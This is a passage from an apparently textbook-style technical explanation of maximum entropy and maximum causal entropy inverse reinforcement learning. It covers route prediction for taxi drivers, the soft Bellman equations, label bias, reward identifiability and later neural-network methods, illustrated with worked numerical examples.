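3. The probability of taking a road is its product from step 2 divided by $Z_s$. A driver turns left at $A$ with probability $0.805/1.805 = 0.446$ and at $J$ with probability $0.527/1.527 = 0.345$.

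The *forward pass* uses these probabilities to count features:

4. Put a probability of 1 on the start and pass it along the roads in the proportions from step 3. The driver reaches $J$ with probability 0.446.
5. Multiply the chance of using each road by its features and add up. The expected number of left turns is $0.446 + 0.446 \times 0.345 = 0.600$, as it should be.

The observer subtracts this from the observed count, adjusts the weight, and repeats both passes.

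A map with loops contains infinitely many routes, so the sum over routes can be infinite. Suppose a driver can make either of two circuits from the same junction, each with a reward of $-0.5$. Each circuit contributes a factor of 0.607, so the two together contribute 1.213. Sequences of two circuits contribute $1.213^2$ in total, sequences of three contribute $1.213^3$, and the sum grows without limit even though every circuit has a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum is finite at the weights that best fit a set of trips that all reached their destinations. It can still diverge during the search for those weights. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the route-choice project that Rawat and Rust describe, reports convergence failures and sudden jumps in error when rewards came close to zero. Its engineers managed these problems with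 careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

### Label bias

The main probabilistic alternative in 2008 was an *action-based model*, which two groups had used the year before. It applies the exponential formula to each decision separately:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward of the best route that begins with action $a$. Ziebart and colleagues compare it with path entropy on three routes of equal reward, two of which share their first stretch of road. The map above has this shape if left turns cost nothing. Path entropy gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the two roads out of $A$ are equally good, so each has a probability of 50%. The routes through $J$ then divide their half between them, which leaves 50%, 25% and 25%.

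Researchers on text labelling had already found this effect and called it *label bias*. The action-based model divides probability separately at each junction, so a route with many branches along it gets less probability than an equally good one with few. The best route may not even be the most probable. If the direct route has a reward of $-0.1$ and the other two have 0, the model still gives the direct route 47.5% and the better ones about 26% each. The probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. On the way back from $B$, all three roads leave from one point, so with equal rewards each route has a probability of one third.

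The action-based model goes wrong in how it values places, not in calculating probabilities junction by junction, which the backward pass also does. Gleave and Toyer prove that such local probabilities reproduce the path distribution exactly if each action has only one possible result and the value of a place counts every way onward. The action-based model counts only the best way onward. With equal rewards, it gives $J$ a value of 0, whereas the backward pass gives it $\log 2$ because two routes lead on from there.

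The choice of model affects the inferred reward as well as the predictions. Suppose drivers choose the three routes in the proportions 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154. Path entropy gives left turns a weight of $-0.64$. The best-fitting action-based model gives them about $-0.34$, because it already favours the direct route for having no branches. It predicts 0.587 left turns per trip, whereas the drivers average 0.6. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues accordingly object, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, that the action-based model has no performance guarantee and that fitting it is not a convex problem, so the search may stop at a local maximum.

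Despite the word "bias", one third each may not be the right answer. Suppose the two routes through $J$ differ only in which side of a small square they pass. Maximizing path entropy still treats them as two routes and puts two thirds of the drivers through $J$. A driver who thinks of "through $J$" as a single option would go that way half the time, as the action-based model predicts. The principle spreads probability evenly over the alternatives it is given, so the modeler has to decide what counts as an alternative. For drivers, that can only be determined from data on their choices.

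### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested path entropy on the same Pittsburgh taxi trips as Ratliff's method. They had used GPS to record 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the positions to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and divided the record into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too noisy or too circular, used a fifth of the rest to fit the models, and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

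The features were 22 counts covering road type, speed, lanes and turns, and all drivers shared one set of weights. To save time and limit loops, the path model considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip. Each model then predicted the route given its start and destination.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
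| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, route with the highest reward | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. It matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than fastest-route prediction did. The action-based model's highest-reward route matched 5.4 points more, so most of the gain came from inferring drivers' preferences with a probabilistic model, and only about one point came from using path entropy. The difference in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the path model gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did, as a geometric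 average. The fastest-route and maximum-margin methods give no probabilities to compare.

Later tests do not clearly show the same advantage over the action-based model. In nine metropolitan areas, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that, with linear rewards, path entropy exactly matched 45.21% of car trips and an action-based model matched 45.24%. With the most detailed rewards, path entropy was slightly ahead for cars (50.07% against 49.88%) and slightly behind for two-wheelers (54.90% against 55.46%). A hybrid model, which counts every route for ten steps ahead and only the best one after that, matched 50.30% of car trips and trained 70% faster than path entropy. The Google engineers suggest that drivers may also consider all their options up to some horizon and approximate beyond it.

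Another problem is that the algorithm Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 computes expected feature counts only approximately. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) show this in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Ziebart confirmed it to them. Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact version and compared the two on taxi trips in Porto, using 13,551 for fitting and 5,808 for testing. The exact version predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest route did. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than the shortest-route rule. This is good evidence for the exact method, but it doesn't overturn the Pittsburgh figures, which came from other data and a restricted set of routes.

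The Pittsburgh features described the roads and turns but not traffic, accidents, construction, weather or time of day, though the drivers considered such things important. When Ziebart and colleagues asked them to rate influences on their routes from 1 (none) to 5 (strong), the averages were 4.50 for accidents, 4.42 for construction, 4.31 for time of day, 4.27 for sporting events and 3.62 for weather.

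The companion study added some of the missing information, namely the time of day, the day of the week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures, which the researchers collected every 15 minutes. When the destination was known, the share of turns predicted correctly rose from 91.0% to 93.2% over 55,725 decisions at junctions. That removes about a quarter of the errors, so at least some of the apparent randomness came from the observer's incomplete record. For whole routes, the share of distance matched rose from 78.79% to 82.6%, but the companion study's model also learned from 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the new features don't account for all of the improvement.

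Ziebart and colleagues attribute the remaining variability to influences their model did not observe. The model still left out weather, sporting events and differences between people. In a separate survey, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 student drivers which route they would take between two familiar endpoints in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and 15 of the 21 changed their route depending on the situation. The taxi model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so lasting differences in their preferences would also have looked random.

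## Maximum causal entropy when outcomes are uncertain

On a road map, a driver's choices determine the route. Whether a patient recovers depends on luck as well as the doctor's choice of treatment, so hospital records vary for both reasons. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues listed this randomness in outcomes as a source of uncertainty separate from the agent's own random choices and from information the observer lacks. Their 2008 path formula does not correctly separate luck from choice.

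### A gamble worth nothing on average

To allow for chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the weight of each path by the transition probabilities along it:

$$p(\tau) \propto e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble whose reward is equally likely to be $+2$ or $-2$. Both have an average reward of 0. The safe path has weight $e^0 = 1$, the winning path $\tfrac12 e^2 = 3.69$ and the losing path $\tfrac12 e^{-2} = 0.07$. The formula therefore gives the gamble a probability of $3.76/4.76$, or 79%.

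The formula also implies that the agent wins 98% of its gambles, although the coin is fair. No policy could produce this, because a policy determines how often the agent gambles but not how often it wins. The formula weights the lucky outcome as if the agent could choose it. Gleave and Toyer describe this as accepting a "log cost" in exchange for a better outcome. Here that cost is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is small compared with a reward of 2.

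In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation. It assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same however the chance events turn out. In this example the partition function is $1 + e^2 = 8.39$ if the gamble is going to win and $1 + e^{-2} = 1.14$ if it is going to lose. The exact formula, which they considered intractable in general, averages over the two cases. It gives the gamble a probability of 50%, but only because the agent gambles 88% of the time when the gamble will win and 12% when it will lose, as if it knew the result in advance. With payoffs of $+1$ and $-100$, which Gleave and Toyer use in a similar example, the gamble loses 49.5 on average, yet the exact formula gives it a probability of 37% and the approximate one 58%.

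The error also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the gamble pays $+3$ or $-1$, for an average gain of 1, and the agent gambles 73.1% of the time, so its average winnings are 0.731. Under the path formula, a weight on money of about 0.10 matches this average, because the formula makes wins more common than losses. The observer would then predict that the agent gambles only 53% of the time. The causal method described below predicts the correct 73.1% and infers a weight of 1.

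### Counting only the entropy of choices

One possible fix is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and maximise the entropy of the distribution over whole paths. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the highest-entropy distribution may not factor into a policy and the true transition probabilities, so the observer has to impose that form as a constraint.

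Suppose an agent chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble on a fair coin toss, and takes the gamble with probability $g$. The entropy of its path is the entropy of the choice plus $g\log 2$ from the coin. With no reward at stake, this total is highest at $g = 2/3$, so maximising it favours the gamble just because its outcome is uncertain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra term "bonus entropy" and warns that it leads to policies that seek out the most random parts of the environment.

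Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, count only the entropy of the choices. They start from the *causally conditioned probability* of the actions given the states. For a path of $k$ steps,

$$P(a \,\|\, s) = \prod_{t=0}^{k-1} P(a_t \mid s_{0:t},\, a_{0:t-1}),$$

where $s_{0:t}$ means the states up to and including step $t$. An ordinary conditional probability would condition every action on the whole sequence of states, including those that came later. The double bar indicates that each action may depend only on what has already happened. The *causal entropy* is the average of minus the logarithm of this probability:

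$$H(a \,\|\, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a\,\|\,s)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} H(a_t \mid s_{0:t},\, a_{0:t-1}).$$

For an agent who takes the original gamble half the time, the causal entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The path entropy is 1.04, of which 0.35 comes from the coin. The ordinary conditional entropy is zero, because the payoff reveals afterwards which action the agent took.

### The soft Bellman equations

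The observer now looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectation $\mu_E$. As with whole paths, a Lagrange multiplier on each feature becomes a reward weight. For fixed weights, the policy has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

Ziebart and colleagues use no discount factor, so $\gamma = 1$. Gleave and Toyer discount the entropy of later choices at the same rate as the reward.

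The solution comes from working backwards from the last decision. In any state, let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$, including everything that follows it. The policy should maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\bigl[Q(a) - \log\pi(a)\bigr]$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero shows that $Q(a) - \log\pi(a)$ must be the same number for every action. Call this number $V$. Then $\pi(a) = e^{Q(a)-V}$, and since the probabilities sum to 1, $V = \log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. Every bracket in the sum equals $V$, so $V$ is also the highest total that the agent can reach from this state. The decision one step earlier is the same problem, with the average of $V$ over the possible next states included in each action's value. This gives

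$$\begin{aligned}
Q_t(s,a) &= \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),\\
V_t(s) &= \log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\\
\pi_t(a\mid s) &= e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are the *soft Bellman equations*, and $Q_t$ and $V_t$ are *soft values*. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define an optimal policy, have $\max_a Q_t(s,a)$ in place of the log-sum-exp in the second line. With $n$ actions, the log-sum-exp lies between that maximum and the maximum plus $\log n$. The third line is a softmax rule with no separate temperature, so larger weights make the choices less random.

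In the original gamble, both actions have a soft value of 0, so the agent takes each with probability 50%. The state has a soft value of $\log 2$ because its soft value also includes the entropy of the agent's choice.

The 2008 formula can also be written with soft values, but its first line then becomes $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \log\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$ (without discounting). For the gamble, this gives $\log 3.76 = 1.32$ instead of 0. The logarithm of an average exponential equals the plain average when all outcomes have the same value and exceeds it when they differ, so the formula overvalues risky actions. The two expressions are equal when each action has only one possible result, as on the Pittsburgh road map, so this error does not affect the comparison of models there.

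### Fitting the weights

The algorithm alternates backward and forward passes as it does for whole paths, but the backward pass now uses the soft Bellman equations:

1. Start with any weights $\theta$, such as zero.
2. At the last step, set $Q_{k-1}(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, since nothing follows. Compute $V_{k-1}$, then $Q_{k-2}$, and so on back to the start.
3. Compute the policy $\pi_t(a\mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}$.
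4. Let $D_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. Work forwards with $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$ to find the probability of being in each state at each step.
5. Compute the policy's feature expectation $\mu(\pi)$ from these probabilities, add a small multiple of $\mu_E - \mu(\pi)$ to the weights, and repeat from step 2 until the two match.

In the example with payoffs of $+3$ and $-1$, the only feature is money. At a weight of zero, the model gambles half the time and wins 0.5 on average. The agent averages 0.731, so the weight rises until it settles at 1, where the model gambles with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.731$.

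Luck can still distort the fit if the observer uses the payoffs that actually occurred. An agent that gambled ten times and won seven would average 1.8 in winnings, but even a policy of always gambling wins only 1 on average, so the weight would grow without limit. To avoid this, Ziebart and colleagues suggest computing the expert's feature expectation from the recorded policy and the known transition probabilities.

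### The worst-case theorem

Ziebart and colleagues justify causal entropy with a theorem that extends the game between forecaster and adversary to sequences of decisions. The forecaster now sees the states one at a time and announces probabilities before each action, and the logarithmic losses add up over the path. The adversary can pick any behaviour $\tilde P(a\,\|\,s)$ that has the feature expectation $\mu_E$, but the states must follow the known transition probabilities. According to the theorem, the policy with maximum causal entropy is the forecast $P$ that achieves

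$$\min_{P}\ \max_{\tilde P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\left[-\log P(a\,\|\,s)\right].$$

Ziebart and colleagues derive this from a general result by Grünwald and Dawid, but the soft values also give a direct proof. Take $\gamma = 1$. Since $\log\pi_t = Q_t - V_t$, the loss along a path is the sum of $V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)$. Each $Q_t$ contains the average of the next $V$, so on average all the $V$ terms cancel except the first. The average loss is

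$$\mathbb{E}[V_0(s_0)] - \theta\cdot\mu_E,$$

which is the same for every behaviour that the adversary may pick. Any other forecast has a higher loss when the agent's behaviour is the maximum causal entropy policy itself, because the average logarithmic loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities.

Suppose an observer of the original gamble knows only that the agent's expected reward is 0, which is true however often the agent gambles. Forecasting a 50% chance of gambling gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the agent does. The path formula's forecast of 79% gives a loss of 0.24 if the agent always gambles and 1.56 if it never does.

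The theorem justifies cautious prediction by an observer who knows only the feature expectation and the transition probabilities. It does not imply that the agent randomises. The adversary may pick the behaviour of an agent that never gambles, and the 50% forecast is still the safest one for an observer who does not know this about the agent. But it is not the best forecast for an observer who has other evidence, such as a reason to think that the agent dislikes risk.

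The condition on transition probabilities can fail when features are hidden. Suppose that blood pressure, the missing feature in the doctors' case, also affects recovery. The patients who receive treatment A would then respond to it differently from the average patient, so transition probabilities taken from a randomised trial would be wrong for them and the guarantee would no longer hold.

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues kept to this distinction, writing that readers should interpret the utilities in their model as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, likewise justifies being as uncertain as possible by the worst-case loss. Later work often treats the model as a claim about the agent. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for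 example, assumes that the expert makes decisions by maximising reward plus an entropy bonus. It shows that this is equivalent to maximising reward alone under a limit on how far the policy may depart from choosing uniformly at random.

That assumption leads to the same equations, but the theorem provides no evidence for it. Economists derive the same equations by assuming an agent who never randomises but responds to private shocks, random additions to each action's value that only the agent sees.

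### Simulated pursuers and helicopters

The tests in 2010 used simulated agents. In one, three agents chased or avoided each other on a four-by-four grid, where each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. Ziebart and colleagues compared causal entropy with a path model that has the same flaw as the 2008 formula, and causal entropy consistently predicted the agents' actions better. At each step, the simulation drew a planning horizon for the agent, and the agent took the best action for that horizon, choosing at random only between tied actions. The apparent randomness came from the horizon, which the observer did not see, and the causal entropy model predicted well without representing it.

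In another test, the researchers simulated five helicopter flights of 100 time steps each, adding noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering. They then inferred a cost function from the flights, once with Ratliff's maximum-margin method and once with causal entropy, and computed the best controller for each. Under the original cost function, the maximum-margin controller did poorly, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal-entropy controller did better than the flights it had learned from. The researchers had added the noise as error, so the test shows that the method can produce a good controller from varied demonstrations when the variation consists of mistakes.

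### A different derivation of the path formula

Snoswell and colleagues kept the 2008 path formula but replaced its approximate derivation with an exact one. Let $q(\tau)$ be the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities along a path, which is the world's contribution to the path's probability. They look for the distribution $p$ that matches the expert's feature counts and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$:

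$$\min_p\ \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The solution is the 2008 formula. The new derivation does not change its predictions, so the gamble still has a probability of 79%.

If $p$ must be the product of a policy and the true transition probabilities, then $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is the product of the action probabilities, and the divergence is minus the causal entropy. This approach therefore has the same objective as maximum causal entropy, and the two differ only in whether $p$ may change the probabilities of chance events. Ziebart and colleagues had already proposed this objective in 2009. Their recursion has the causal form, although the printed version appears to be missing a logarithm.

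Gleave and Toyer's objection applies to the path formula however it is derived. If a path includes a chance event with probability $\epsilon$, no policy can make that path's probability exceed $\epsilon$, but the formula can assign it a higher probability. They add that guided cost learning, a method for environments too complex to list state by state, relies on the path version and is well founded only when outcomes are certain. Path distributions for uncertain environments still appear in textbooks, including the one by Gammelli and colleagues.

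Snoswell and colleagues tested their exact algorithm on FrozenLake, a standard problem in which chance affects an agent's moves across a slippery grid of 16 cells. They measured error as how much worse a policy optimal for the inferred reward did than the truly optimal policy, summed over all cells. With 50 recorded paths, their algorithm had an error of 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm. But its error did not fall to zero with more paths, even though every path came from an optimal policy. They traced this to the slippery ice, because even an optimal policy reaches the goal only about 82% of the time. When they kept only the successful paths, the error fell to zero, as one would expect from a formula that treats bad luck as a choice. Discarding the failures worked here, but in general it would also discard evidence about which risks the agent was willing to take.

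## Rewards that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

In the causal entropy model, every reward leads to exactly one policy, but different rewards can lead to the same policy. This can be easy to miss when the reward is built from a short list of hand-chosen features, since only one weighting of them may fit the recorded behaviour. If the reward can be any function of state and action, many rewards fit that behaviour perfectly, and they can lead to different behaviour when the agent's circumstances change.

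### What choice probabilities reveal

With a temperature $\lambda$, the softmax rule is $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$. The formulas so far had $\lambda = 1$. Dividing the probabilities of two actions removes $V$:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

The ratio of two actions' choice frequencies determines the difference between their values, divided by the temperature. It does not determine the temperature itself, or how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows.

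If the reward and the temperature both double, the soft values double too, and every choice probability stays the same. The doctors who gave treatment B three times as often as A might value B by 1.10 more at a temperature of 1, or by 11 more at a temperature of 10. We cannot tell from the record whether a doctor is erratic and thinks the choice matters a lot, or is steady and thinks it matters little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that choices identify only the ratio of reward to temperature. The ratio is enough to rank policies, but not to compare two people's rewards or to weigh an inferred reward against a cost in money. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the choice probabilities unchanged in all of them. A payment of known size would help. If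 the agent values money in proportion to its amount, a one-off payment of one unit for choosing $a$ raises the log odds of $a$ by $1/\lambda$, which gives the temperature.

Suppose now that the temperature is known. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule and writing out $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ in this formula can be any function of the state. Each choice of $V$ gives exactly one reward, for which $\pi$ is the optimal soft policy. $V$ can vary because a problem with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free.

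Setting $V$ to zero gives the reward $r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which reproduces the behaviour perfectly. An observer can compute it by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, without considering consequences. Such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one produced by habit or a faulty machine. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the agent maximises anything, with or without an entropy bonus.

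Any two rewards in the family differ by $c(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s')$ for some function $c$ of the state. Adding this term is called *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On average, the amount deducted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, so the agent's expected total reward changes only by the value of $c$ at the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

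### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B. In either room it can press a red button, which leads to B, or a blue one, which leads to A. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the agent presses red 75% of the time in both rooms.

Let $d$ be how much more the agent earns per step in room B than in room A, and let $b$ be how much more it earns for pressing red than for pressing blue. The same buttons work in both rooms, so B's soft value exceeds A's by exactly $d$. The log odds of pressing red are therefore $b + 0.9d$, and the record requires

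$$b + 0.9d = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the agent may like room B ($d = 1.22$, $b = 0$), or it may like the red button and not care where it leads ($d = 0$, $b = 1.10$). Shaping with $c = -1.22$ in room B and 0 in room A turns the first reward into the second.

Swapping the wires, so that red leads to room A and blue to room B, changes the log odds of pressing red to $b - 0.9d$. The agent that likes room B now presses red 25% of the time, while the agent that likes the red button still presses it 75% of the time. Making the agents less patient also distinguishes them. With the original wiring and a discount factor of 0.5, the first agent presses red 65% of the time and the second 75%.

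The difference between the rewards is harmless while the environment stays the same. Starting in room A, always pressing red earns 11.0 more than always pressing blue under either reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward in the family, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor do not change. But in an unchanged environment, copying the expert's policy would be almost as useful to the observer as inferring a reward.

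How the observer writes down the reward also matters. Of "1.10 for whatever leads to room B" and "1.10 for pressing red", only the first still holds after the rewiring. Before the rewiring the two are equivalent, so the observer has no reason from the record to prefer either.

### Assuming part of the answer

Economists usually assume the reward of one action in each state. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, call this the *anchor action* and credit the proof that it identifies the reward to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The anchor is often doing nothing, with a reward of zero. For the anchor $a_0$, the family formula then becomes

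$$V(s) = -\lambda\log\pi(a_0\mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s').$$

This gives one linear equation and one unknown per state. Solving the equations yields $V$, and the family formula then gives the reward of every other action.

The anchor has to be right, however. If the observer assumes that pressing blue earns zero in both rooms, the calculation gives $d = 0$ and $b = 1.10$. These values fit the behaviour perfectly, but they are wrong for an agent that really likes room B, because pressing blue there earned it 1.22. An arbitrary anchor is good enough, as Kang and colleagues point out, for an observer who wants any reward compatible with the behaviour, but not for predicting the effect of new wiring.

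*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the observer anchor the reward by fixing its average over any chosen mix of actions in each state, not just its value for a single action. A hospital might have a second dataset that lists patients' conditions and outcomes but not their treatments. The average outcome for each condition can then serve as the average reward under usual care. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 paths of such outcome data gave a mean squared error in the reward of 0.210. A zero-reward anchor, which was correct in this simulation, gave 0.443 with the same method and 2.253 with an older one. Real outcome data would help only if they measured what the doctors were trying to achieve.

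The observer can also assume a form for the reward. If it depends only on the room, then $b = 0$ and the agent likes room B. If it depends only on the button, then $d = 0$ and the agent likes red. A list of features also restricts the form of the reward, so whoever writes the list may choose between these explanations before looking at any behaviour.

An expert's behaviour can sometimes show that the reward does not depend only on the state. Each button leads to the same place from either room, so an agent that cared only about rooms would press red equally often in both. If it pressed red 75% of the time in A and 50% in B, no state-only reward would fit. Even when the reward does depend only on the state, that may not be enough to identify it. Suppose that every morning state leads to an afternoon state and every afternoon state to a morning one. Adding 1 to the reward of each morning state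 and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the reward of each afternoon state then changes no choice. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the states do not divide up in this way.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time. Among those that explain the same behaviour, they look for the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features. Their algorithm finds the fewest changes exactly by working backwards from the last step and extending each period of constant reward as far as the policy allows. Preferring few changes is reasonable if the agent's goals are stable. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose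 the reward with the smallest mean square along the expert's behaviour. They say that this selects one representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

Applied to the two rooms, these assumptions give three different rewards, all of which fit the original record exactly:

| Assumption | Extra reward in room B ($d$) | Extra reward for red ($b$) | Predicted share of red after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
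| Reward depends only on the room | 1.22 | 0 | 25% |
| Pressing blue earns zero in both rooms | 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Smallest mean square | 0.55 | 0.61 | 53% |

### Watching the agent in a second environment

The observer can instead watch the agent's choices after the rewiring. If the share of red presses falls from 75% to 25%, then $b + 0.9d = 1.10$ and $b - 0.9d = -1.10$, so $b = 0$ and $d = 1.22$. The observer can then conclude that the agent likes room B without having assumed it.

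Cao and colleagues prove that, given the temperature, an observer can learn the reward up to a constant from two environments that differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can turn the same reward into the same new reward. For instance, if neither button ever affected which room came next, rewiring the buttons would not show what the rooms are worth.

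Their simulation had ten states, five actions and a random reward, and the observer knew the policy exactly. The reward fitted to one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but was far from the true reward. When they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, fits from six random starting points all came close to the true reward, apart from a constant.

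In practice, the second environment must differ enough from the first to give an accurate estimate of $d$. In the two rooms, changing the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.89 identifies $d$ in principle, as the difference in log odds divided by 0.01. But an error of 0.01 in the log odds would cause an error of 1 in $d$, almost as large as $d$ itself. The reward must also stay the same in both environments. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but a driver who moves to another city may come to want different things.

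An observer who can choose the environments needs only a few to identify the reward, though observers of people rarely have that much control. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that identifies a reward on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ from a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$, so a thousandfold increase in the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments.

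### How much data the estimates need

Several results from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly estimates improve once an assumption has picked out one reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards linear in known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded paths. They measure error by its effect on behaviour, so differences between rewards that produce the same choices count as zero error, and the guarantee does not cover them.

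Without a feature list, the error shrinks more slowly as data is added. Belomestny and colleagues study rewards that vary smoothly with $d$ continuous state variables, and prove upper and lower bounds on the squared error that both shrink roughly as $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $\beta$ measures smoothness. With $\beta = 2$, halving the squared error takes about 4 times the data for four state variables and 32 times for sixteen.

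Kang and colleagues avoid estimating transition probabilities, which is very hard with many state variables. They fit the action values directly by minimising the sum of two penalties, one for giving the recorded actions low probability and one for violating the soft Bellman equation at the anchor actions. They prove that, for a model with a fixed set of parameters, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the search reaches the best solution even when the reward is not linear.

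The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* has a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is a lower limit on the probability of any action. If $p$ is one in 10,000, this factor is 100. The actual error may be smaller, but the bound grows because the observer learns the value of an action from how often the agent takes it, and so has little data on actions the agent almost never takes. An observer can therefore easily copy an expert who hardly varies, but cannot measure most of the reward from that expert's choices.

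### Neural networks in place of chosen features

The early applications depended on features that people had carefully designed. One table tennis system included the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) replaced such features with a neural network that computes a cost, or negative reward, directly from a robot's raw state.

The difficulty was the partition function, since nobody can sum over all the movements of a robot arm. Finn and colleagues estimated it from a sample. If the robot produces paths $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ from a distribution $q$, then

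$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $c_\theta(\tau)$ is the network's cost for the path. Dividing by $q$ corrects for paths that the robot produces more often than others. The algorithm runs the robot, uses the new paths to update the cost, improves the robot's controller under that cost, and repeats. The samples thus come increasingly from low-cost paths, which contribute most to $Z$. One of the tasks was to place a dish gently in a rack. Because a flexible network can fit the demonstrations with many different costs, the researchers also had to add penalties that favoured simple ones.

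In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also from 2016, Ho and Ermon trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from an imitator's, while training the imitator to make its pairs indistinguishable from the expert's. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's search for weights that separate the expert from earlier policies, with a network in place of the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour trace both adversarial imitation and maximum causal entropy to the problem of finding the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. Adversarial training is good at imitation, but once the imitator matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its output no longer carries information about the reward.

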